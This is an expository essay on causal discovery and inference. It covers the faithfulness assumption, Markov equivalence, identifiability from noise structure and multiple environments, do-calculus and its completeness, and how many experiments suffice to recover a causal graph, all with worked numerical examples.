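Spirtes and Zhang give three reasons for assuming faithfulness anyway. The assumption explains an independence by the absence of a causal connection instead of by large effects that happen to cancel. For any given graph, a smooth prior over effect strengths gives exact cancellation zero probability. The faithful explanation also has fewer free parameters. The online notebook *Graphical Causal Models* adds that unfaithfulness takes an "elaborate conspiracy" among the mechanisms, which almost any change in one of them would destroy.

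The probability argument works only if the prior gives some probability to missing arrows but none to cancellations. A smooth prior would give zero probability to both. The required prior seems reasonable for effects that nobody has tuned, but thermostats are designed to cancel the effect of the weather, and bodies regulate their temperature in much the same way, so cancellation should be expected in such systems.

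*Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) identifies a subtler failure, in which every arrow leaves a visible dependence but the procedure still gets directions wrong with unlimited data. Suppose patients choose a pill's colour, a coin flip determines its strength, and only the strength affects recovery. The recorded variable "pill" combines colour and strength. Colour preference and recovery are each related to the pill but not to each other, so step 4 wrongly directs the edge from recovery to the pill. But preference and recovery are also independent given the pill, which a v-structure would not allow. The conservative variant of the algorithm checks for this and leaves such edges undirected. *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) still uses that variant for its orientation step.

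### Near-cancellations and sample size

Real effects rarely cancel exactly, but with finite data a near-cancellation looks the same. If the outdoor temperature has a direct effect of 1.01 instead of 1, its correlation with the indoor temperature is about 0.007. A test at the usual 5% level needs about 77,000 observations to have an even chance of detecting this correlation. With a direct effect of 1.001, it needs nearly eight million. With fewer observations, the algorithm will usually return the wrong arrows without warning. Once the test detects the correlation, no independences remain and the algorithm returns no arrows.

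For any sample size, some faithful model is close enough to cancellation that the algorithm fails. So although the algorithm's error goes to zero for each faithful model as data accumulate, no single rate holds for all of them. Glymour and colleagues conclude that, in general, the method provides no error probabilities for a finite sample and no confidence intervals for the graph.

Stronger assumptions restore such guarantees. *The Reduced PC-Algorithm* (2018) describes one, restricted strong faithfulness, which requires the correlation between directly connected variables to stay above a threshold under every condition the algorithm might test. Peters and Bühlmann warn that assumptions of this kind can be very restrictive. The results can also depend on the order in which the user lists the variables. When Colombo and Maathuis tried 25 orders on yeast gene data, about 2,000 of the roughly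 5,000 edges in each result appeared in at most half of the orders.

Yudkowsky's essay unintentionally shows how inferred causal directions can depend on a single test. He uses an invented survey of 422,742 people to argue that being overweight and using the internet both reduce exercise, rather than the reverse. The argument depends on weight and internet use being independent, and he puts the share of internet users at about 14% among both overweight people and others. The more precise shares are 13.8% and 14.1%, and in a sample this large the difference is just significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.04). An algorithm using that cutoff would keep all three edges and orient none of them.

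### Whether simplicity favours the true graph

Another LessWrong essay, Zack Davis's *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal*, set off a debate about whether compression could replace causal assumptions. Davis imagines records of 140,000 days showing whether it rained, whether a sprinkler was on, and whether the sidewalk was wet and slippery. A textbook method builds a graph by adding the variables in any chosen order and drawing arrows only from earlier to later ones. If it starts with rain and the sprinkler, both point to wetness, which points to slipperiness. If it starts with wetness, arrows run from wetness to the sprinkler and from both to rain. Both graphs reproduce all the probabilities. But if somebody keeps the sidewalk dry with a tarp, the chance of rain stays at 1/4 in the first graph and falls sharply in the second.

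One reader replied that the data do favour the sensible graph, because it needs eight probabilities and the other needs nine. By a standard measure of description length, an unnecessary parameter adds about ½ log₂ n bits for n observations, or 8.5 bits for 140,000 days. Leaving out a necessary arrow adds a number of bits proportional to n. With enough data, the smallest graph that fits therefore gives the shortest description.

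A second reader renamed the variables so that wetness became camping, the sprinkler became swimming, slipperiness became eating s'mores, and rain became being tired. The nine-parameter graph is now the plausible one, because in it camping leads to swimming and both make people tired, whereas the eight-parameter graph has tiredness and swimming causing camping. The reply was that the numbers would not stay the same. If camping caused both swimming and tiredness, the two would almost certainly be correlated, and the eight-parameter graph would no longer fit. This reply again assumes faithfulness, which rules out the exact cancellation needed to keep them independent.

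The sceptic then asked how any amount of data could show whether camping causes swimming or the reverse. One way is to find a third variable related to only one of them. If people swim more on Tuesdays but do not camp more, this suggests that camping causes swimming, because if swimming caused camping, camping would also be more common on Tuesdays. The sceptic's counterexample was a family that camps every Fourth of July at a site without a lake. The holiday is then related to camping but hardly to swimming, which wrongly suggests that swimming causes camping. The sceptic added that it is hard to find a variable related to only one of lead exposure and children's intelligence, because social class affects everything and nobody measures it directly.

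A commenter on *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* points out that weak effects make all such comparisons difficult. If the correlation is 0.1 between A and B and also between B and C, a linear chain predicts a correlation of 0.01 between A and C, while a v-structure predicts zero. It takes about 38,000 observations to have an even chance of telling 0.01 from zero. Small measurement errors or hidden common causes could easily produce a correlation of that size.

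Compression often eliminates absurd graphs, as its defenders say, but it does so because the world contains few fine-tuned cancellations. Spirtes and Zhang note that a simple statistical model may predict better at a given sample size, which can justify using it even if the causal relations are complicated. Preferring the simplest causal model, by contrast, is a substantive assumption about the mechanisms that exist in the world. Compression also can't distinguish between graphs in the same Markov equivalence class. For yes-or-no variables, the chain, its reverse and the fork all need five parameters.

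### Restricting the form of the equations

A different kind of assumption can choose between equivalent graphs. Suppose that X and a noise term N are independent coin flips with the values 1 and −1, and that Y = X + N. There are four equally likely cases:

| X | N | Y | X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The straight line that best predicts Y from X leaves an error of N, which has the same distribution whatever X is. The line that best predicts X from Y is Y/2. Its error, shown in the last column, is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, because it is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2 and never 0 when Y is 0. So if one variable causes the other through a linear equation with independent noise, X must be the cause.

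This works in general for Y = bX + N unless both X and N are Gaussian. The backward error and Y are both weighted sums of X and N. According to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two such sums of independent variables can be independent only if the variables are Gaussian. In 2006, Shimizu and others extended the result to any number of variables in their linear, non-Gaussian, acyclic model.

The restriction to linear equations is essential, because without it the table also fits a model in which Y comes first, taking the values −2, 0 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. X then has the same sign as Y, or a sign decided by a coin flip if Y is 0. Similarly, Spirtes and Zhang report that without limits on the form of the function, any two continuous variables allow a model with independent noise in both directions.

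They also argue that non-Gaussian noise should be common in linear systems, since a sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if all of them are. But sums of many small influences come close to Gaussian, and the closer they come, the more data it takes to find the causal direction. They say the practical question is whether real noise is non-Gaussian enough.

Curved relationships can reveal direction even with Gaussian noise. If Y = X² + N and the noise N is small, the errors in predicting Y from X are equally large for every X. When predicting X from Y, a Y near 0 means X is near 0, but a Y near 9 means X is near either 3 or −3, so the uncertainty about X depends on Y. Peters and colleagues prove that when every equation adds independent noise to some function of the direct causes, the distribution determines the graph, apart from special cases such as the linear Gaussian one.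 Their proof doesn't require faithfulness, only the weaker condition that no arrow is superfluous.

Other results cover a model in which the measuring instrument distorts the sum, for example by taking its logarithm. Direction is harder to determine from categorical data, and Glymour and colleagues caution that turning continuous data into a few categories can erase the evidence of direction. The 80% table in the previous section looks exactly the same in both directions, so none of these methods would help with it.

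Peters and Bühlmann found a way to determine causal direction even in linear Gaussian models, by assuming that all noise terms have the same variance. Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N both have variance 1, so Y has variance 2. A model in which Y causes X would need noise of variance 2 for Y and 1/2 for X, which breaks the assumption. So with two variables, the one with the smaller variance is the cause. The method also recovered the right graph in all 100 runs of the thermostat simulation.

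But the inferred direction depends on the units. If somebody records Y/2 instead of Y, then Y/2 has variance 1/2, and X equals Y/2 plus independent noise that also has variance 1/2. The equal-variance assumption then holds exactly for the wrong direction. Peters and Bühlmann suggest the assumption for variables from a similar domain, which might include readings from a set of identical sensors. In simulations with ten variables and unequal noise variances, their method did no worse than the PC algorithm. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019) extends the theory to some cases with unequal variances.

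### Data from several environments

Differences between places or periods can provide the missing information without any assumption about the form of the equations. Suppose that the forward model behind the 80% table describes one town, and that a second town has the same mechanism for Y, but only 20% of its people have X = 1. The two towns then compare as follows:

| | First town | Second town |
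|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P(Y = 1) | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| P(X = 1 given Y = 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P(X = 1 given Y = 0) | 0.2 | 0.06 |

If X causes Y, the towns differ in only one way. If Y causes X, they must differ in both the frequency of Y and the mechanism for X, and these two differences must combine to leave the second and third rows unchanged.

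*Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) turns this reasoning into theorems. It builds on a result by Bruno de Finetti about exchangeable sequences, in which the order of the observations carries no information. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no observations behaves like repeated flips of a coin whose unknown probability of heads was first drawn at random. The paper gives conditions under which pairs (X, Y) behave as if two unknowns were drawn independently, one for how often X occurs and one for how Y responds to X.

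Two cases per environment are then enough for a test. Suppose symptoms cause diagnoses, and we have data on patients from many hospitals. Once we know a patient's symptom, knowing another patient's symptom does not help predict the first patient's diagnosis, because it is evidence only of how common the symptom is at that hospital. But when we predict a patient's symptom from their diagnosis, knowing another patient's diagnosis generally does help. In simulations with 100 to 4,000 environments, the share of correctly identified directions approached 100%. The experiments used 10,000 environments for graphs with three variables and 100,000 for graphs with four. *Do Finetti* (2024) builds on these theorems to estimate the graph and the effects of interventions together.

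A town with a different frequency of X resembles a town where someone intervened on X, so the difference between towns is, in a sense, a natural experiment. The records must show which cases came from the same environment, because merging the towns produces a single table that does not reveal causal direction. The theorems also assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and mechanisms that vary independently. That last condition would fail if hospitals with sicker patients also employed better diagnosticians. The method also cannot identify causal direction if the mechanisms do not vary at all.

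### Questions on which equivalent models agree

Part of the graph may be enough to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose that exercise and sleep are related as in the 80% table, in an unknown direction, and that good sleep raises the chance of passing a test from 0.4 to 0.7. The test's difficulty also affects the result, but is unrelated to sleep and exercise. The PC algorithm then finds sleep → result ← difficulty and leaves the edge between exercise and sleep undirected. Both graphs in the class imply that getting everyone to sleep well, instead of badly, raises the pass rate by 0.3. But they imply different effects for exercise. If exercise improves sleep, getting everyone to exercise instead of no one raises the pass rate by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Otherwise, it has no effect.

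*Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) restates a general criterion that Perković proved in 2020. If there are no hidden common causes, all graphs in the class give the same formula for the effect of X on Y exactly when no path that could lead from X to Y starts with an undirected edge. Sleep meets this condition because its only possible path to the outcome starts with an arrow, but exercise does not meet it. When the criterion fails, one can still calculate the effect for every graph in the class and report the smallest, which for exercise is zero.

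*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* pursues the same goal with a few interventions. The procedure starts with all candidate models that fit the observations, carries out an intervention on which their predictions differ, and discards the models that were wrong. It repeats this until the remaining models agree on every intervention up to a chosen cost. Unlike observation alone, this guarantees that the remaining models correctly predict the results of all these interventions, including those nobody carried out, provided the true model was among the candidates.

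The team tried the procedure on neural networks that classify images of coloured digits. In the training images, the ink colour matched the size of the number, so networks that relied on shape and networks that relied on colour gave the same answers. Certifying what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The procedure's weak point is its list of candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, certificates could be wrong without any sign of it. Twenty further random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates.

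## Proofs of what a known causal graph adds to observation

If the causal graph is known, every common cause has been measured and positivity holds, then the observational distribution determines the result of every possible intervention. The proof takes only a few lines. It assumes the graph is already known, whereas the PC algorithm and related methods try to recover the graph from data.

By the definition of conditional probability, any joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each giving that variable's probability given the earlier ones. If there are no hidden common causes, each factor only needs to mention the variable's direct causes. In the drug example, where severity influences both prescription and recovery, the product is:

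P(severity, drug, recovery) = P(severity) × P(drug | severity) × P(recovery | severity, drug)

An intervention on the drug replaces the equation for the drug and no other. It therefore deletes the middle factor and fixes the drug's value in the last one:

P(severity, recovery | do(drug)) = P(severity) × P(recovery | severity, drug)

The general rule, called the truncated factorisation, gives the joint distribution after do(X = x) as the product of P(v | direct causes of v) over every variable v except X, with X set to x wherever it appears. Every factor in this product comes from passive records. For the drug, summing over severity again gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

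Deleting a factor is the same as dividing by it, and Lemberger and Oblin (2020), in *Reconciling Causality and Statistics*, use this to derive the adjustment formula. Write pa for the values of X's direct causes and v for the values of all the variables, with X equal to x. Then:

P(v | do(x)) = P(v) / P(x | pa) = P(v | x, pa) × P(pa)

Summing over everything except the outcome and the direct causes, and then over the direct causes, leaves:

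P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, pa) × P(pa), summed over the values of pa

The proof needs positivity because it divides by P(x | pa), which must not be zero. The same division gives a second way to do the arithmetic, by weighting each treated patient. Mild patients have a 0.2 chance of getting the drug, so each treated mild patient counts as five. Severe patients have a 0.8 chance, so each treated severe patient counts as 1.25. The 90 recoveries among treated mild patients then become 450, and the 200 among treated severe patients become 250, for a total of 700 in a population of 1,000.

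If X has no direct causes among the variables, there is nothing to adjust for, and observing X = x gives the same predictions about the other variables as setting X to x. In Lemberger and Oblin's example, someone who has observed how the pressure in a room varies with an air pump's speed can predict what the pressure will be when they set the speed themselves.

The factorisation also covers plans with several steps. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, applies it to two treatments with another variable between them. A doctor might give a first drug (a₁), wait for a test result (l) that the drug affects, and then choose a second drug (a₂). Deleting the factors for both drugs gives P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ P(y | a₁, l, a₂) × P(l | a₁), summed over test results. Each test result is weighted by its frequency among patients given the first drug, not its frequency in the whole population.

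### The same table under a second graph

Now return to the case in which severity is a result of the drug. The arrow between them turns round, and the product becomes P(drug) × P(severity | drug) × P(recovery | severity, drug). Under the first graph, an intervention removes the link between drug and severity, but under the second the link stays:

| | Severity affects prescription | Drug affects severity |
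|---|---|---|
| Share of severe cases if everyone takes the drug | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share of severe cases if no one does | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Recovery rate if everyone takes the drug | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Recovery rate if no one does | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Effect of the drug | +0.10 | −0.14 |

Whether the drug raises recovery by 10 points or lowers it by 14 depends only on the graph. Under either graph, the drug raises recovery by 10 points within each level of severity. Under the second, it lowers recovery overall because it makes more patients severely ill, and adjusting for severity would leave that harm out of the estimate.

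Three variables can be ordered from earliest to latest in six ways, and each order has a graph that reproduces the table exactly. The drug's effect on recovery is +0.10 in the order severity, drug, recovery, and −0.14 in the two orders that begin with the drug. In the other three, recovery comes before the drug, so the effect is zero.

Adjustment does not require measuring every direct cause of X. The back-door criterion, which Pearl published in 1993, describes which sets of variables are enough. It uses the notion of a path, a chain of arrows that may point in any direction. Conditioning on a set of variables blocks a path in two situations:

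- The path contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C whose middle variable is in the set.
- The path contains a common effect A → B ← C, and neither B nor anything that B affects is in the set.

A set of variables is enough to adjust for when estimating the effect of X on Y if X affects none of them and together they block every path from X to Y that starts with an arrow into X. Severity meets both conditions in the first drug graph, where it blocks the path drug ← severity → recovery. It doesn't in the second graph, because the drug affects severity, and the right choice there is to adjust for nothing.

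### A hidden common cause with a measured mechanism

Adjustment fails when nobody has recorded the common cause, but the effect may still be identifiable. Let X be smoking, M tar in the lungs and Y lung disease, and suppose that an unmeasured gene influences both smoking and disease. Suppose also that smoking causes disease only through tar, that the gene does not affect tar, and that tar has no hidden common cause with smoking or disease. In an invented population, half of the people smoke, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. The disease rates are:

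| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Non-smokers | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The proportion with the disease is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78 among smokers and 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22 among non-smokers. The observed difference is 0.56, but some of it may be due to the gene.

The front-door formula splits the effect of smoking on disease into two parts that observational data can determine. Nothing distorts the relation between smoking and tar, so making everyone smoke would give 90% of people tar, and making no one smoke would give 10%. For tar and disease, the only misleading path is tar ← smoking ← gene → disease, and adjusting for smoking blocks it. The adjusted disease rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 if everyone had tar and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 if no one did.

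Combining the two parts, the disease rate would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 if everyone smoked and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42 if no one did. The causal effect is 0.16, less than a third of the observed difference. In symbols, with x′ running over both values of smoking:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) × Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) × P(x′)

In one model that produces these numbers, half the population carries the gene, and exactly those people smoke. The disease rate is 0.2, plus 0.2 for people with tar and 0.4 for people with the gene. Smoking then accounts for 0.16 of the observed 0.56 difference, and the gene for 0.40. But suppose there is no such gene and smoking adds the 0.4 by some route other than tar. The table stays the same, but the causal effect is now the whole 0.56. The formula therefore depends on the assumption that smoking causes disease only through tar.

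### The three rules of do-calculus

Adjustment and the front-door formula each apply only to certain graphs. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) restates the three rules of do-calculus, which apply to any causal graph. In these rules, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, and one set separates two others if it blocks every path between them.

- **Rule 1** drops or adds an observation. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
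- **Rule 2** exchanges an intervention for an observation. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and out of Z.
- **Rule 3** drops or adds an intervention. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and into Z. (The arrows into a member of Z stay if it affects something in W.)

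We remove the arrows into X because an intervention cuts X off from its usual causes. For rule 2, removing the arrows out of Z leaves only the paths by which Z and Y could be related without Z affecting Y. If all of those paths are blocked, observing Z gives the same distribution of Y as setting Z. For rule 3, removing the arrows into Z leaves only Z's own influence, and if none of it reaches Y, setting Z makes no difference to Y. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) shows that rule 1 is redundant, because whenever it applies, rule 2 can turn the observation into an intervention and rule 3 can then delete that intervention.

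Bareinboim and colleagues apply the rules to the "napkin graph", for which neither adjustment nor the front-door formula works. The graph could describe a school that recommends tutoring based on last year's exam score. The recommendation affects whether pupils attend tutoring, and attendance affects whether they pass this year. Two unrecorded factors also play a role: parental support influences last year's score and attendance, and ability influences last year's score and this year's result.

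Comparing pupils who attended with those who did not is misleading, because weak pupils get more recommendations. Adjusting for last year's score blocks that path but creates another problem. The score is a common effect of support and ability, so among pupils with equal scores, those with less support tend to be more able. Adjusting for the recommendation, which depends on the score, has the same flaw. The rules provide a way out:

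1. By rule 3, P(result | do(attendance)) = P(result | do(attendance), do(recommendation)). Once somebody has set attendance, the recommendation has no way left to affect the result.
2. By rule 2, this equals P(result | attendance, do(recommendation)). With the recommendation set, the only misleading path between attendance and result runs through last year's score. The score is a common effect on that path and is not in the condition, so the path is blocked.
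3. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals P(attendance, result | do(recommendation)) / P(attendance | do(recommendation)).
4. The recommendation depends only on last year's score, so adjusting for the score turns both parts of the fraction into observed quantities.

The result is:

P(result | do(attendance)) = Σ P(attendance, result | recommendation, score) × P(score) / Σ P(attendance | recommendation, score) × P(score), with both sums over the scores

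For example, suppose that half of the pupils are able and half, independently, have supportive parents. Last year's score was high for pupils with at least one of these advantages. The school recommends tutoring to 90% of low scorers and 10% of high scorers. A pupil's chance of attending is 0.1, plus 0.6 if the school recommends it and 0.2 if the parents are supportive. The chance of passing is 0.2, plus 0.1 if the pupil attends and 0.6 if the pupil is able. In the raw records, the pass rate is about 5 points lower for pupils who attended than for the others. Adjusting for last year's score gives a gain of about 5 points from tutoring. The formula gives the true gain of 10 points without using data on support or ability.

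### When no derivation exists

An analyst may fail to remove the do-operator from an expression because the effect is not identifiable, because they missed the right steps, or because the rules of do-calculus are too weak. Pearl conjectured that the rules are strong enough, and in 2006 Huang and Valtorta proved this, as did Ilya Shpitser and Pearl independently. Do-calculus is therefore complete, meaning that if the observational distribution and the graph determine an effect, some finite sequence of the rules and ordinary probability steps leads to a formula for it.

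Both proofs rely on an algorithm that either returns a formula or reports failure. It sorts the measured variables into groups whose members are linked by chains of hidden common causes. In the smoking example, smoking and disease form one group and tar forms another. The observational distribution splits into one factor per group, and each factor is the distribution of that group under an intervention that sets all the other variables. Here the factors are P(m | x) for tar and P(x) × P(y | m, x) for smoking and disease. Summing the second factor over smoking gives the distribution of disease under do(tar), which is the inner part of the front-door formula. Shpitser notes that the algorithm never has to backtrack, because each step only removes arrows and so cannot prevent a later one. This keeps it fast even for large graphs.

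Huang and Valtorta show that every step of their algorithm follows from rules 2 and 3 and ordinary probability. The other half of the proof shows that whenever the algorithm fails, there are two models with the same graph and the same observational distribution but different effects. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) extends the result to effects in a subgroup, such as a second treatment's effect on patients with a particular test result.

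The simplest graph for which observation cannot determine the effect of X on Y has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of both. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with this graph. In both, a hidden fair coin determines whether patients take a drug, and without intervention a quarter of takers and four fifths of non-takers recover. The models differ only for patients whose treatment does not match their coin, who exist only if somebody intervenes. In the first model, these patients always recover, so giving everyone the drug leads to a recovery rate of 5/8 (half of the patients recover at a rate of 1/4 and the other half at a rate of 1). In the second, they respond to the drug like everyone else, so the rate is 1/4.

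The observational distribution and the graph are the same in both cases, so a regression, a neural network and do-calculus all cannot distinguish them. Positivity also holds, so gaps in the records do not cause the failure. Tian and Pearl's formula from earlier, which needs no graph, limits the rate to between 1/8 and 5/8, and this graph does not narrow that interval. Methods that give a single answer here must add something, such as a restriction on the form of the equations.

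In larger graphs, the obstacle is a structure that Shpitser and Pearl call a hedge. It consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other, with the variables in each group linked by hidden common causes. Only the larger group includes the treatment, and both groups affect the outcome through the same final variables. In the simplest graph, the larger group is X and Y, and the smaller is Y alone.

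Shpitser later found a mistake in a published corollary about hedges. According to the corollary, an effect is identifiable only if no hedge exists for any subset of the treatments. But in a counterexample that Ema Perković brought to Shpitser's attention, the effect of setting two treatments together is identifiable, although the effect of setting one of them alone is not. The mistake does not affect the algorithm or its completeness.

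In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) give the first formal definition of completeness and confirm that the classical results satisfy it. But they also prove that do-calculus is incomplete when the investigator has an arbitrary collection of partial tables. In their example, a hidden variable affects X and Z, X causes W, and Z causes T. The investigator has tables for X with Z, X with T and Z with W, and wants the table for W with T.

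Suppose each variable takes its two values equally often, and write a for the correlation between X and W, b for that between Z and T, and c for that between X and Z. The tables give c, ca and cb, and the unknown correlation between W and T is cab, which equals ca × cb / c. If c is zero, this expression is undefined, but W and T are then independent, so the answer is still certain. Kivva and colleagues show that no single formula made of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions works for every model, and do-calculus produces only such formulas. An analyst could treat c = 0 as a separate case, so the tables contain enough information even though the rules of do-calculus cannot derive the answer. This limitation does not affect an investigator who has the full observational distribution.

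### What the calculus contributes

Do-calculus needs the observational distribution and the causal graph, both of which must come from outside the calculus. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that the method treats the conditional distributions of the measured variables as known, or at least as learnable from enough data.

A reader of Pearl's blog post *Can DAGs Do the Un-doable?* (2018) complained that this is circular, because calculating whether X causes Y requires a graph, and anyone who has the graph already knows the answer. The complaint is partly right, since a graph without any route from X to Y rules out an effect before any data are seen. But the first drug graph is compatible with a drug that cures, kills or does nothing, and it implies a gain of 10 points only when combined with the table.

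The calculus derives consequences of a graph that are hard to see by looking at it, such as the formula for the school. It can also show that the planned measurements will not be enough to identify an effect. If the smoking records contained only smoking and disease, the graph would be the simplest one in which the effect cannot be identified. Measuring tar as well would make the effect identifiable, and the investigator could work this out before collecting any data.

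Researchers can also use the rules to apply experimental results from one population to another. In Pearl's example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the effect in New York, where a variable Z has a different distribution. If Z is age, they should reweight the results for each age group by New York's ages. If Z is language proficiency, which reflects age but does not affect the outcome, and the cities have the same age distribution, they should use the Los Angeles result unchanged. If Z is a biomarker through which the treatment works, they should weight the results for each biomarker level by how often that level occurs among New Yorkers with the given treatment. The researchers can derive all three formulas with the calculus, but they need other knowledge to determine which kind of variable Z is.

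Methods that learn a graph from data still need causal input. In the comments on the blog post, Pearl argues that faithfulness and additive noise are causal assumptions, because they restrict the mechanisms that generate the data. On this view, the methods in the previous section replace knowledge of particular arrows with a general assumption about all of them.

### Which parts of a graph data can refute

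Data can contradict a graph, because its missing arrows can have observable consequences. The alarm graph, for example, would be wrong if burglaries made calls more likely even among cases in which the alarm went off. This test relies on the causal Markov condition but not on faithfulness, which is needed to remove an arrow because two variables turn out to be independent.

A causal graph can also imply equalities other than independences between measured variables. In the formula for the school, the recommendation appears only on the right side, so the formula must give the same answer for pupils with and without one. With the numbers above, it gives a gain of 10 points for both. If the recommendation itself motivated pupils to study, the two answers would generally differ, which would be evidence against leaving out an arrow from recommendation to result. Shpitser explains that the nested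 Markov factorisation, a refinement of the factorisation into groups, captures every equality that a graph with hidden variables implies for the observed distribution.

The statistician Igor Mandel, whose question prompted Pearl's post, worries about wrong graphs that the data appear to confirm. He imagines a researcher who measures the water, fibre, carbohydrates and calories in many foods but has never heard of fat or protein. Water is correlated with calories, so the researcher concludes that it affects them. Mandel's simplest diagram has arrows from water, fibre and carbohydrates to calories and no connections among the three ingredients. Data could refute this diagram, because it implies that the ingredients are independent, whereas in real food more of one leaves less room for the others. But if the researcher adds arrows between the ingredients, every pair of variables is connected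 and the graph fits any data. The arrow from water to calories remains, and Pearl replies that no method can remove it without a further assumption.

Observation cannot refute either drug graph, because each can reproduce any distribution over its measured variables. The same is true of the smoking graph and its three measured variables. Observation also cannot reveal a hidden common cause of two variables that an arrow already connects. Adding a hidden common cause of prescription and recovery to the first drug graph would leave its predictions about passive records unchanged, but the effect of the drug would go from exactly +0.10 to undetermined. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, concludes that causal assumptions, unlike statistical ones, cannot be verified even in principle without experimental control.

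## How many experiments are needed when the graph is unknown

If passive records cannot verify a causal graph, an investigator who starts without one can look for it by experiment. An experiment here means randomising a chosen set of variables together and observing the resulting distribution. Passive observation counts as an experiment that randomises nothing. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) worked out how many experiments guarantee finding the whole graph.

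The analysis assumes perfect data, so each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent given which others, and sample size doesn't matter. It also assumes faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no selection bias. The investigator can randomise any variable but knows nothing in advance about the arrows in the graph.

### What randomising reveals and hides

Suppose the variables are the activity levels of genes, and a biologist sets the activity of gene A at random. Any gene whose activity then varies with A's must be an effect of A. But randomising A also stops its own causes from affecting it, so if gene B does not vary with A, B may be a cause of A, or the two may have no connection.

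What an experiment shows about a pair of variables therefore depends on how many of the two it randomises:

| Variables randomised | Name of the test | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two | Directional test | Whether the randomised variable directly affects the other |
| Neither | Adjacency test | Whether an arrow connects them, but often not which way it points |
| Both | Zero-information test | Nothing about this pair |

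One directional test and one adjacency test are enough to determine how two variables are causally related. Two directional tests are also enough if each randomises a different variable of the pair.

### One variable at a time

Suppose that gene C affects both A and B, and that B affects A. The biologist can find all three arrows with two experiments. She first randomises A. B and C do not vary with A, but they are correlated with each other, so an arrow connects them. She then randomises B. Now A varies with B but C does not, and A and C are still dependent whatever the value of B. Since B does not affect C, the arrow between them must run from C to B. The first experiment showed that A does not affect C either, so the arrow between A and C must run from C to A. The effect of B on A must be direct, because it cannot pass through C.

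Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines prove in *N-1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* that, for any N above two, N − 1 experiments are enough if each randomises a different variable, in any order. They also show that fewer may not be enough. Suppose the biologist stops after N − 2 experiments, and the two genes not yet randomised both affect all the others. Every experiment will have shown that an arrow connects these two genes, but none will have shown its direction. Choosing each target based on earlier results does not help in the worst case, because the biologist may still be unlucky every time.

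This is already far fewer experiments than under the textbook advice to vary one factor while holding all the others constant. For ten genes with three activity levels each, Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that the textbook method could take at least 295,245 experiments, compared with nine.

### Several variables at once

If an experiment can randomise any number of variables, independently of each other, the worst case falls to log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down. Eight genes take four experiments instead of seven. In this design, R marks a gene that the experiment randomises:

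| Gene | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | – | – |
| B | R | – | – | – |
| C | – | R | – | – |
| D | R | R | – | – |
| E | – | – | R | – |
| F | R | – | R | – |
| G | – | R | R | – |
| H | R | R | R | – |

The rows are the numbers 0 to 7 in binary, with R in place of 1 and the digits in reverse order. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so every pair of genes gets a directional test in at least one of the first three experiments. The fourth experiment is passive observation, which gives every pair an adjacency test.

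The fourth experiment is needed only because of gene H. The first three all randomise H, so they cannot distinguish a gene that affects H from one that has no connection with it. With seven genes, the biologist could leave out the last row and column, and three experiments would be enough.

No design can do better in the worst case, which is a graph with an arrow between every pair. An experiment that randomises k of N variables tests the direction of the arrow in k(N − k) pairs. This number is largest when k is half of N, so one experiment on eight genes can test at most 16 of the 28 pairs. The other 12 pairs lie within two groups of four, which the next experiment can at best halve. For up to four variables, randomising groups takes as many experiments as randomising one variable at a time, but for 1,000 variables it takes 10 instead of 999.

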